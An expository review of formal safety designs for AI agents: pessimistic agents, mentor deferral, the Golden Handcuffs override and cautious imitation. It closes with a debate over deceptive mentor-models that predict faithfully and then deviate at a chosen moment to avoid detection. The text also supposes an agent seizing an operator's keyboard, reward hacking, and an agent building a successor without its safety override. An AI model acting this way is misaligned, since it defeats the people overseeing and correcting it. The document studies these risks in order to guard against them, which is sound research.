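The proof uses an altered copy of the true world, like the twin worlds that make the literal rule useless. In this copy, every reward is zero forever once E has occurred. c_E is the copy's prior probability divided by the true world's.

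As with the twins, the ratio between the two probabilities stays the same until E happens. If the true world's posterior is 0.5 and c_E is 0.001, the copy's posterior is 0.0005.

The agent keeps the copy whenever β is greater than 1 minus the copy's posterior, because the other models' posteriors then cannot add up to more than β. Any policy that causes E at the next step then has a pessimistic value of zero, because it earns nothing in the copy. If another policy has a pessimistic value above zero, the agent prefers it; otherwise, it asks the mentor. In both cases, the agent does not cause E itself.

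The copy of the true world could still drop out of the plausible set if bad luck made it look improbable. Cohen and Hutter bound this risk using 1 divided by the true world's posterior. The expected next value of this number equals its present value, like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 100. Likewise, the true world's posterior has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior. That 1% covers the agent's whole life, so the risk doesn't add up with each step.

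The designers only need an upper limit on the computing time and memory required to recognise E, so that they can make the list of world-models large enough to include the copy. They don't have to describe E, or even think of it. For example, a list of all worlds that a program can simulate in polynomial time covers every event that a program can recognise in polynomial time. The event may also be an action with delayed effects, such as opening a valve that will flood the basement tomorrow, although recognising such an action usually takes more computation than recognising the flood.

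The theorem has two corollaries. First, if a program within the same limits can recognise actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent never takes one approaches 1 as β approaches 1. Second, with the probability given by the theorem, the agent cannot use an unprecedented event to gain more reward, because it assigns zero value to every plan once the event has occurred.

The theorem requires less of the mentor than supervision would. A supervisor has to recognise a dangerous action before the agent takes it, which may be impossible if the danger lies in a long and complicated sequence of actions. Cohen and Hutter's mentor does not have to recognise such a sequence, as long as the mentor would not carry it out.

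### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 0.01, and c_E is 0.001. The copy then has a prior of 0.00001. To limit the chance of failure to 1%, the designers need

1 − β = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

so β has to be 0.9999999. With β at 0.99, the formula gives a probability of at least −999, which is no guarantee at all. In general, the theorem guarantees nothing unless 1 − β is smaller than the copy's prior probability.

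Cohen and Hutter reply that w(μ) is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor can choose all the actions for an initial period and the agent can then use its posterior as a new prior. If this raises the true world's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the designers can increase 1 − β by a factor of 90. But uneventful mentoring does not raise c_E, however long it lasts.

The designers can choose a β close enough to 1 to cover any given event, but no single β covers every event, because there are always more complicated events with a smaller c_E. Under a prior that halves a world's weight for every extra bit in the program that simulates it, a c_E of 0.001 allows about ten bits to describe the event. If the description takes 100 bits, c_E is about 10⁻³⁰. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the bound as looser than the one for their own agent because it also depends on the complexity of the environment.

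### A mentor who tosses a coin

The agent does not always become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter found a counterexample in which the mentor chooses between two actions, heads and tails, by tossing a fair coin. Heads brings a reward of 1 and tails 1/2, so the mentor earns 3/4 per step on average. Whatever β is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

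This is because the agent has to match the mentor's value from every position, including those where it is about to choose tails. With a discount factor of 0.9, if it alternated between heads and tails, its value just before each tails would be 0.737, below the 0.75 it needs. It has to make up for each tails by soon choosing heads more than half the time.

Suppose an observer is comparing two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it slightly favours heads. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% certain that the coin favours heads. E would have a small probability if the mentor made every choice, but it has probability 1 with the pessimistic agent.

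This is compatible with the safety theorem. If β is high enough, the agent probably leaves the decisive action to the mentor, who eventually tosses heads at the wrong moment. But the theorem's guarantee is limited, because a mentor who would rarely cause an event when acting alone may be certain to cause it in positions the agent has brought about. So it isn't enough to know that the mentor avoids catastrophes in ordinary circumstances.

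Encouragingly, the example also shows that the agent can do better than its mentor, who chooses tails half the time even though heads is clearly the better action.

### Whether the truth is on the list

The safety theorem requires realizability only for the world-models, because its proof does not use the mentor-models. If the agent misunderstands its mentor, it may ask at the wrong times and perform badly, but the bound on causing E still holds. Leaving the true world off the list is more serious, because the theorem then no longer guarantees that bound.

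Cohen and Hutter respond to this concern by arguing that if the list includes every world a computer could simulate, the assumption that it includes the true one is innocuous. This is a good answer to the problem of the ramp that is fatal only when wet, since the weather affects what happens in many computable worlds.

This answer creates two problems. First, a prior that halves a world's weight for every extra bit in its program gives a world with a 1,000-bit program a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, although an initial period of mentoring can raise this. Second, no computer can do the calculations for the full list. If the designers shorten the list to make the calculations feasible, they lose their reason for believing that it contains the true world. For example, the robot cannot exactly simulate a real office building that contains computers more powerful than its own.

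*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of what can happen when the true theory is not among those a learner considers. The learner starts with two equally probable theories, that a coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount, but the coin is fair. Suppose the theories give heads a probability of 0.6 and 0.4. Each head then multiplies the odds on the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If there are ten more heads than tails, which is not unusual after 100 tosses, the learner is 98% sure that the coin favours heads, and if there are ten more tails than heads, it is 98% sure of the opposite. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

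A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 would plan for only one of the two theories at such times. More generally, the safety proof relies on the true world's posterior probability being unlikely to fall far. No similar guarantee holds for a world-model that is only approximately right. Evidence can reduce the probabilities of such a model and its altered copy to almost zero.

Bengio and colleagues note that if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner's posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy, even when the true theory is not among them. But a theory can be close in this sense because it predicts ordinary days well, and still be wrong about the rare day when the ramp is fatal.

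### Whether the altered copy is on the list

A list of world-models may offer no protection even if it contains the true one. None of the three hypotheses of Kosoy's robot describes a world where everything is normal until someone drives into a pond, so a pessimistic robot with that list could ignore the pond. Cohen and Hutter therefore include every world that fits within certain limits of computing time and memory. Their proof would also work for any other list that has an altered copy of each of its worlds for each event the designers care about.

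This condition is rarely met in practice. A model of a building's physics would not normally include a reward that stops forever when a particular event occurs. If the designers know about a danger, they could add the copy by hand and give it a generous prior. For dangers they haven't thought of, the agent has to rely on the breadth of its list of world-models.

### Too much computation

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is tractable only with very simple lists of models. They give an algorithm for a close approximation, but it evaluates every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to its planning horizon. For a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, this horizon is 22 steps. If the robot has two actions and each can lead to ten results, it must check 20²², or about 4 × 10²⁸, sequences at every step in each model it keeps.

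They reply that the design is an ideal, and that any progress in approximating Bayesian reasoning will benefit it too. This is plausible for the agent's performance, which depends on the most probable worlds, but less so for its safety. In the example above, the proof requires the agent to track an altered copy whose posterior may be as low as one in ten million. An approximation can describe the probable worlds very well and still leave out an improbable one that the agent's safety depends on.

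### Useful novelties

The theorem applies to good and bad events alike. If nobody has ever set off the fire alarm, the robot probably won't either, even when there is a fire. It can learn that the alarm is harmless by watching the mentor use it, but it needs the mentor for every new kind of action that is improbable enough to be fatal in one of the world-models it still considers plausible.

Cohen and Hutter reply that pessimism cannot cripple the agent, since it performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run. They add that the agent will probably do better than a human mentor. They hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice and use patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen. An agent with β at 0.99 should be able to use most of these patterns, which would also give it an advantage over a program that simply imitates the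 mentor.

This second reply uses a much lower β than the safety theorem does. With β at 0.9999999, the agent can rely only on patterns that are almost certain, and people probably miss far fewer of those. Cohen and Hutter do not show that any single value of β makes the agent both safe against a complicated catastrophe and clearly better than a human.

A moderate β may still prevent some kinds of harm. Cohen and Hutter discuss an agent whose reward depends on what an operator types at a keyboard. The agent may consider one world-model in which its reward is whatever number someone enters, and another in which its reward is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models assigns this plan no more value than it has under the second model, in which seizing the keyboard would not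 satisfy the operators. If the models have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, a β of 0.7 is enough to keep both. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument and ask for more rigorous ones.

### Rejecting actions that might cause harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same idea to check the actions of another program. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the committee goes by the member who predicts the highest probability of harm, it cannot underestimate the true probability, whereas a majority vote could overlook a danger that only the correct member sees. In practice, the check leaves out theories that are much less plausible than the others.

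The check ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. For example, if four theories have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, an α of 0.05 keeps the first three and an α of 0.01 keeps all four. The check rejects an action if the probability of harm under any kept theory is above a limit C.

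Suppose the designers accept a probability δ that the check will ever fail in this way. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept. For a prior of 0.01 and a δ of 1%, α has to be below 0.0001. This is less extreme than the 0.0000001 in the earlier example because the check only has to keep the true theory and needs no altered copy. However, every theory has to predict the probability of harm, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent can avoid a catastrophe that nobody has defined. The designers don't have to define harm exactly, but they need a source of data about it, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

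They tested the check on an "exploding bandit", a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are present or absent, and an unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. All 1,024 possible lists are equally probable at first. Each reward also includes random noise. If the reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Otherwise an episode lasts up to 25 steps.

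Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simpler check that uses the average probability of harm over all theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The theorem applies only when α is close to 0. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so even a δ of 10% requires an α below 0.0001.

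The limit C also matters. A check that used the true theory still allowed many explosions when C was 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

When the check rejects every action, the episode ends because there is no mentor to take over. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit excessive caution first among their open questions. Some simple theories may keep predicting harm from a harmless action no matter how much data the agent has. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

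## Treating simple unprecedented events as dangerous

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, described in an April 2026 paper, is cautious because it considers very low rewards possible. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After a long period of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from trying something new and a risk of rewards as low as −L. "Golden handcuffs" is a term for pay so generous that an employee cannot afford to leave.

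Suppose the delivery robot earns 0.9 per step and L is 1,000. It discovers a new scheme that would bring either a reward of 1 forever or −1,000 forever. The robot tries the scheme only if it puts the probability of disaster below about 1 in 10,000. If the worst reward it considered possible were 0, it would accept a risk of almost 10%. The same reasoning discourages reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy its designers did not intend.

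### The algorithm

The agent has one or more mentors. At each step t, it does the following:

1. If it is partway through a stretch of following a mentor, it lets that mentor act.
2. Otherwise, with probability η(t) = t^(−1/3), it picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for H(t) steps.
3. Otherwise, it calculates V*, the highest expected value of any policy under its current beliefs. If V* is −1 or lower, a mentor acts for this one step.
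4. Otherwise, it takes the action that leads to V*. Ebtekar and Cohen call this the optimizing policy.

In every case, the agent then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

The random stretches in line 2 let the agent learn what its mentors can achieve. The chance of starting one falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000. Each stretch lasts H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, that is about 12 steps at step 1,000 and 23 at step 1,000,000, so the agent gradually learns about longer-term consequences.

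Line 3 is the safety override. No policy in the true world has a value below 0, so a prediction of −1 is always wrong. The agent treats such a prediction as a sign that it doesn't understand its situation well enough to act alone.

Line 4 is ordinary Bayesian planning. The agent averages over all its plausible world-models, whereas Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst one. This agent doesn't need mentor-models, and it plans as if it would choose every later action itself, so it doesn't count on a mentor to rescue it.

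### The prior

The agent's prior covers every environment that a program can simulate, and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program. This is like filling a computer's program tape with coin flips, where a particular 20-bit program appears with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, uses the same kind of prior. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by this prior, though AIXI may do badly in any one of them. Ebtekar and Cohen keep AIXI's way of planning and add the negative rewards and the mentors.

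The prior includes the twin worlds that made the literal rule useless, but it gives some of them far more weight than others. A twin's weight depends on how many bits a program needs to specify the step at which things go wrong.

### Stopping complexity

The stopping complexity of a history is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the history one symbol at a time and halts right after its last symbol. The program cannot look ahead, and its input has no marker showing where the history ends.

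*Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) compares this to telling a driver which exit to take on a long road. "Take exit 734" includes a number that gets longer the further away the exit is. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" is equally short wherever the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not a valid instruction, because the driver cannot know an exit is the last one until it is too late.

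For example, suppose the robot has driven up a ramp thousands of times, always in dry weather. Here are two possible histories:

- At step 734,218, the ramp is dry and the robot drives onto it as usual. Nothing distinguishes this moment from many earlier ones, so a program that halts here has to contain the number 734,218 or something equally long. This takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.
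- At step 734,218, the rain sensor reads "wet" for the first time and the robot drives onto the ramp. A program can halt here by following the instruction "stop when the robot first drives onto the ramp in the wet". This instruction would be equally short at step 50 or step 50 million. Suppose it takes 12 bits.

The second moment is easier to single out because something has just happened for the first time. *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) introduced stopping complexity in an attempt to formalise Karl Popper's view that a law of nature must forbid something. The paper represents a law by the observations that would refute it. A moment has low stopping complexity if an observation has just refuted a simple law, such as "the robot never uses the ramp in the wet".

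Few moments in the agent's lifetime can be simple in this sense. As Andreev and colleagues explain, there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, and each can halt at most once on a given history. The agent therefore meets fewer than 1,024 moments with a stopping complexity below ten bits, however long it runs.

Some time steps are simple for reasons unrelated to danger. Step 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, which a program can express in far fewer than 20 bits, so the agent treats it as more novel than the step before. Every step near the beginning is also simple, because small numbers take few bits to describe.

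### Why a simple moment triggers the override

Let q be any program that halts at the present moment, and let k be its length in bits. The proof of the safety theorem turns q into a world-model in which disaster begins now.

 

A fixed program of b bits runs q alongside a simulation of some ordinary world. The simulation produces the observations and rewards, and q reads the resulting history. The combined world behaves normally until q halts, after which every reward is −L.

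Until now q has not halted, so the combined world has predicted the agent's experience exactly as well as the ordinary world inside it. This is true of every ordinary world the agent considers. Whatever the agent has experienced, it must therefore assign a probability of at least 2^−(b+k) to the hypothesis that a reward of −L begins now and never ends. If that probability is p, then even the best policy has an expected value of at most

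V* ≤ 1 · (1 − p) − L · p = 1 − (L + 1)p

This is −1 or lower if p is at least 2/(L + 1), and then a mentor acts.

The full proof adds up the contributions of all programs that halt at this moment. Their total weight is the stopping probability, the chance that a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips halts at exactly this moment. By the theorem, the optimizing policy never acts when the stopping probability is at least 2^(b+1)/(L + 1), and never takes an action that would raise it to that level.

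Suppose b is 5 and L is 1,000,000. If the robot drives onto the wet ramp, the probability of disaster is at least 2⁻¹⁷, so the value of this action is at most −6.6. The robot takes the lift if that looks good enough, and otherwise leaves the decision to a mentor. On the dry ramp, a 20-bit program lowers the upper limit on the value of driving only from 1 to 0.97, so the theorem doesn't prevent the robot from driving.

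One demonstration on a dry day therefore doesn't settle what happens on a wet one, as it did for the robot with three hypotheses.

### How large L has to be

Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history so far, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen deduce that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimizing policy never causes E before a mentor does. C is a constant that is the same for every event. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of about 10³⁰ · 2^C.

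The catastrophe does not have to be simple, provided it cannot happen without some simple event that the mentors would never cause. A full description of a flooded basement may be very long, but if the flood requires somebody to open a particular valve, L only has to cover "the robot opens the valve". If the mentors are short programs, E can be "the agent takes an action that no mentor would take". This is less useful for human mentors, because a program that predicts what a person would never do is likely to be extremely long.

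A single demonstration may not be enough to permit an action. The optimizing policy can cause E for the nth time only if

n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^−(K(E) + C)

with logarithms to base 2. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for E, the mentors have to cause E at least 36 times before the agent may do so by itself.

Applying the formula to the trivial event "the agent takes a step" gives the length of an initial period in which mentors must choose every action. If the designers choose the minimum L for a catastrophe whose description is 30 bits longer than that of the trivial event, the unknown C cancels out and this period lasts at least two million actions.

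### How often the override can operate

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which V* is −1 or lower, over the agent's whole life, is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w_μ)

Here w_μ is the prior probability of the true world μ. Under the universal prior, ln(1/w_μ) is about 0.69 times the number of bits in the program for the true world. The bound does not grow with time, so the override eventually stops, although the random stretches with mentors continue at a falling rate.

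The number of false alarms is limited because each one is a prediction error. For V* to fall to −1, the agent must assign an average probability of at least 1/L to negative rewards over the steps that matter to it. If the true rewards are never negative, these predictions keep failing, and each failure shifts the agent's belief towards worlds like the true one. The agent starts with a probability of w_μ for the true world, so the total error is limited. A larger L allows more false alarms because it makes the agent sensitive to smaller probabilities of disaster.

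### Performance relative to the best mentor

The agent's shortfall at each step is the value that the best mentor would achieve from the agent's current position minus the agent's own value, or zero if the agent is ahead. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3) · ln T. So for any small ε above zero, the expected number of steps with a shortfall of at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The sum of the unsquared shortfalls may grow faster, roughly as T^(5/6), which is still sublinear.

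The comparison covers every mentor that the agent picks with more than negligible probability. The agent has to match whichever mentor is best at the moment, so one could be good at navigation and another at handling parcels.

The exponent 2/3 comes from a compromise over how often to follow a mentor at random. If the probability falls as t^(−a), the number of random stretches up to step T grows as T^(1−a). The bound on the loss from wrong predictions about the mentors grows as T^(2a), because rarer demonstrations allow larger errors. The two rates are equal when a is 1/3, and both are then T^(2/3).

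Cohen and Hutter proved only that their agent eventually matches its mentor. This bound improves on that by giving a rate, but it becomes informative very late. One term in the bound is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). No squared shortfall can exceed 1, so the total over T steps cannot exceed T anyway, and the bound is uninformative until this term is smaller than T. For an L of 1,000, that takes more than 2 × 10²⁰ steps, and each doubling of L multiplies the time by 64. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but if L is large enough to cover a complicated catastrophe, the agent has no meaningful performance guarantee on any realistic timescale.

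Like the 2020 agent's performance results, the shortfall ignores past mistakes, so protection from traps has to come from the safety theorem.

### Compared with the 2020 agent

The safety guarantee is stronger than the 2020 agent's in three ways. It holds with certainty rather than with high probability. It covers any event that a program can recognise, however long the program takes, whereas Cohen and Hutter have to set limits on computing time and memory. It also does not depend on the prior probability of the true world.

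The last difference comes from how the two proofs construct a disastrous world. Cohen and Hutter alter a copy of the true world, so their agent is safe only while the true world remains reasonably probable. Ebtekar and Cohen alter every world on the list at once, and their argument does not rely on the true world. The optimizing policy would therefore avoid simple unprecedented events even if the true world were missing from the prior. But without the true world in the prior, the limit on false alarms and the performance theorem would no longer hold, so the agent might need its mentors indefinitely.

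The constant C remains a serious obstacle to choosing L. It includes the length of the program that combines the two simulations, and it depends on the programming language the designers use to measure complexity. Ebtekar and Cohen do not calculate it. Because C is in the exponent, underestimating it by ten bits makes L about a thousand times too small. The 2020 agent has a similar problem, since nobody can calculate c_E for an unforeseen catastrophe.

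### Benefits the agent gives up

Like the 2020 agent, this one cannot distinguish good novelty from bad. Suppose the robot finds a route that would let it hand over the day's last parcel before nine o'clock, which no mentor has ever done. Handing over the last parcel before nine is a simple event, so with a large enough L the robot will not be the first to do it. Likewise, it would not be the first to carry out a cure for a disease if the cure required an action that was simple to describe and that no mentor had ever taken.

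Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that this can prevent the agent from reaching superhuman performance. The agent can still improve on its mentors in ways that are hard to single out, for instance by combining familiar actions more efficiently. But many improvements eventually pass a simple milestone, such as the first delivery in under ten minutes, and a larger L blocks more of these improvements.

Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that these are safe. Any one mentor can set a precedent, so adding mentors gives the agent more freedom but also raises the risk that a reckless mentor will set a bad one. They leave it to experiments to determine whether some value of L is both safe and useful in real tasks. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the override.

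### Replacing the ideal predictor

No computer can run the agent exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate its predictions, citing research that attributes the success of deep learning to a similar bias toward simple explanations. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines how such an approximation would affect the agent's decisions.

A planning agent's choice of actions determines where its predictor needs to be accurate. A network may be very accurate on average over its training data and still be far too optimistic about an action that rarely occurs there. A planner that searches for high predicted values will tend to choose that action.

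Suwandi measures the network's accuracy by d, the number of bits by which its average prediction loss per training episode exceeds that of the ideal predictor. Let c be a limit on how many times more often the agent reaches a situation than the training process did, and let δ be the probability that the agent enters a situation beyond this limit. If the total return can vary by at most 1, the error in a policy's predicted value is at most

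δ + √(c · d · ln 2 / 2)

If d is 0.001, c is 10 and δ is zero, the error is at most 0.06. But in Golden Handcuffs the return can range from −L to 1, which multiplies this limit by L + 1. With an L of 1,000, the limit rises to about 59, far more than the gap of 1.9 between a good prediction of 0.9 and the override's threshold of −1. To reduce the limit to 1, the network's excess loss would have to be about 3,500 times smaller.

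Suwandi shows that a more cautious threshold can ensure that the approximate agent defers whenever the ideal agent would. Raising the threshold by the largest possible error achieves this, but with an error of 59 the threshold would be 58. Since no value exceeds 1, the agent would then defer at every step.

Unprecedented situations are harder still, because the accuracy guarantee is weakest in the rare situations where the override matters most. Suwandi proves that the guarantee for a particular history weakens in inverse proportion to its probability in training. If a history occurs one time in a million in training, an average excess loss of 0.001 bits is compatible with an excess loss of 1,000 bits after that history.

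An approximate agent may be unsafe even if it defers to the mentor exactly when the ideal agent would. Suwandi constructs a counterexample in which only one of two such agents avoids a particular event. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee depends on when the agent defers and on which actions it chooses when it acts alone, so an approximation has to preserve both.

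## Imitating the mentor and asking where predictions of the mentor disagree

An agent that only imitates its mentor has to predict what the mentor would do next, and it can ask the mentor when its predictions conflict. It doesn't need a world-model or a reward. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) design such an agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They prove that if the mentor would be very unlikely to cause an event, the event stays unlikely when the agent makes most of the choices.

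"Fully General Online Imitation Learning" reports that all earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the environment resets, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Without resets, one wrong action can take an imitator into a situation the mentor would never have reached, where the mentor's past examples no longer help. The paper's agent works in any environment and keeps learning from the mentor for as long as it runs.

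### Taking the lowest probability

The imitator has a list of mentor-models, which may be infinite, and gives each a prior probability. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the plausible ones, by the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' check. A smaller α keeps more models.
2. It finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives to each action, and takes the action with that probability.
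3. It asks with whatever probability is left over, and the mentor then chooses the action.
4. If the mentor chose, it updates its posterior by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the delivery robot has kept three models of how its mentor chooses between the ramp and the lift.

| | Ramp | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The robot takes the ramp with probability 0.7 and the lift with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. If Model 3 is true, the mentor takes the ramp 80% of the times the robot asks, so the overall probability of the ramp is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.86.

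The robot asks because its models' predictions differ, not because the mentor is unpredictable. If all three models gave each action a probability of 0.5, the robot would choose between the actions at random and never ask. If any model it has kept gives an action a probability of zero, the robot never takes that action on its own.

### How much the imitator asks

Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, A the number of actions, and w the prior probability of the true mentor-model, which must be on the list. Cohen and colleagues prove that

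expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ S, where S = A · (24/w + 12) / α³

Because the sum is finite, θ must go to zero. The agent may still ask infinitely often, but the bound implies that the expected number of questions in T steps is at most S^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which is sublinear.

As in Bengio and colleagues' check, the chance that the agent ever drops the true model is at most α/w, so the designers have to set α well below w. With w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and two actions, S is about 5 × 10¹⁵, and the bound on the number of questions is uninformative until the run is longer than that many steps. Halving w, and α with it to keep α/w the same, makes S about 16 times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether a better proof could improve it.

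The proof starts from the fact that the posterior-weighted average prediction of the n most probable models converges to the truth, as does the average for the top n − 1. The two averages differ only by the nth model, so if that model has a posterior share of at least α, its predictions must converge too. The kept models therefore come to agree, and the sum of their squared disagreements is finite. But the agent tests its models only when it asks, which it does with probability θ, so the proof bounds the sum of θ · θ², or θ³.

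The imitator can do far better than the bound. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using four yes-or-no features such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The imitator had 531,441 mentor-models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with a client making a request in about three-eighths of the steps, it asked the mentor for help an average of 487 times per run. The theorem's value of S for this example is above 10⁵⁰. A client would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't follow the right pattern, but no client left. However, the true model was among the mentor-models, and the environment was very simple.

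### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

As long as the true model is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the mentor would be to take it. Asking adds at most θ times the mentor's probability. An action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as probable as it would be if the mentor chose, or 1.2 times in the robot's example. These factors multiply over several steps. If θ is 0.2 for ten steps, a sequence of ten actions is at most 1.2¹⁰, or about six, times as probable.

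As θ falls, the factors approach 1. The bound on asking is only an average, though, and an unlikely event might coincide with an unusually long period of asking, so the final theorem is weaker than a fixed ratio. Let p be the probability that the event occurs within t steps if the mentor makes every choice. Let P be the probability that it occurs with the imitator while the true model remains among those kept. The proof shows that

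P · exp(−(t² · S / P)^(1/3)) ≤ p

So as p approaches zero, P must too, but extremely slowly. For a run of 1,000 steps with S = 5 × 10¹⁵, the theorem guarantees that P is below 1% only if p is less than about 10 to the power of minus 34 million. The cruder argument that each step can at most double the probability gives a stronger guarantee here, but still requires p to be below about 10⁻³⁰³.

The guarantee is much more useful for events the mentor would never cause. If p is zero, P is also zero, and the imitator can cause the event only after dropping the true model. The chance of dropping it is at most α/w over a run of any length. The theorem also assumes that the environment and the mentor respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

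### Models that predict well until a chosen moment

A mentor-model is a program, and a long enough program could simulate intelligent beings with aims of their own. Such a model might predict the mentor perfectly for years, gaining probability under Bayes' rule, and then make one false prediction when it would do the most damage. The inner alignment problem is the danger that a training process selects a program that performs well in training but has the wrong aims.

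The cautious imitator has a defence against these deviating models. If one of them predicts that the mentor will now drive the robot down the stairs, the true model gives this a probability of zero, so the robot asks the mentor instead of acting alone. The mentor's choice is then evidence against the deviating model. Michael Cohen therefore announced the result on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021).

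Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", objected that the paper assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian calculation represents the training process, which has to choose among models, some of which may deviate. Hubinger then withdrew the objection.

### How many questions deviating models could cost

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a more lasting difficulty in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose there are N decisions and N equally probable models, one of which is true. On one decision, all the false models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different false model predicts that the right action would be catastrophic. The agent cannot tell which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore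 grows as 1/w, and Christiano thought that w was probably below 2 to the power −10¹⁴.

Cohen agreed that the number of questions could be no lower in this case, and that the paper's bound was worse. But he considered the case unrealistic, at least early on. Most false models make obvious mistakes, so each question might eliminate about half of their weight, and the number of questions would grow only as the logarithm of 1/w. Later, when only models that predict well remain, the number would depend on how much weight the deviating models have relative to the true model.

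Kosoy sketched an algorithm with this property for a mentor who has two actions and never chooses at random. It requires the designers to know that the true model has a prior of at least δ and that the deviating models have a total prior of at most ε. The agent discards every model with a prior below δ. It then asks the mentor unless all the remaining models agree, or those predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, a margin too large for the deviating models to produce.

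At first, each question eliminates roughly half of the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight is about ε, each question eliminates at least one model with a weight of δ or more. The total number of questions is therefore roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε is 0.001 and δ is one in a million, the agent asks about 1,000 questions. A total proportional to 1/δ would be about a million.

Christiano accepted this result for mentors who never choose at random, and expected something like (ε/δ)² for those who do. But he thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. If a correct model takes a trillion bits to describe, a deviating one could easily be 100 bits shorter. Under a prior that favours short programs, the deviating model would have about 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the correct one.

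Cohen replied that a deviating model has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to deviate, so the part that predicts honestly should be shorter than the whole model. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the program that produces it, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. A compressed file can unpack into a larger one in the same way.

They also disagreed about whether deviating models would spread out their attacks. Cohen argued that many would choose the same few important moments, so one question to the mentor would expose them all. Spreading out would use up the mentor's time, but no single model would gain from doing its share. Christiano replied that a competent deviating model would avoid a moment when detection was nearly certain and choose one when it was less likely. Cohen answered that no such moment exists, because the agent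 asks whenever a model it has kept deviates.

Cohen's last point means that, if α is low enough, the dispute is mostly about how many questions the agent asks. The agent could become unsafe if its designers set α too high at first, or raised it because they were tired of answering questions. Koen Holtman, another commenter, gave an example with ten billion equally probable models. With an α of 0.0001, the agent keeps only 10,000 of them, so the true one is probably missing, and the agent doesn't ask if the models it kept all make the same wrong prediction. With an α below one in ten billion, it keeps every model, but the paper's bound on the number of questions becomes enormous.

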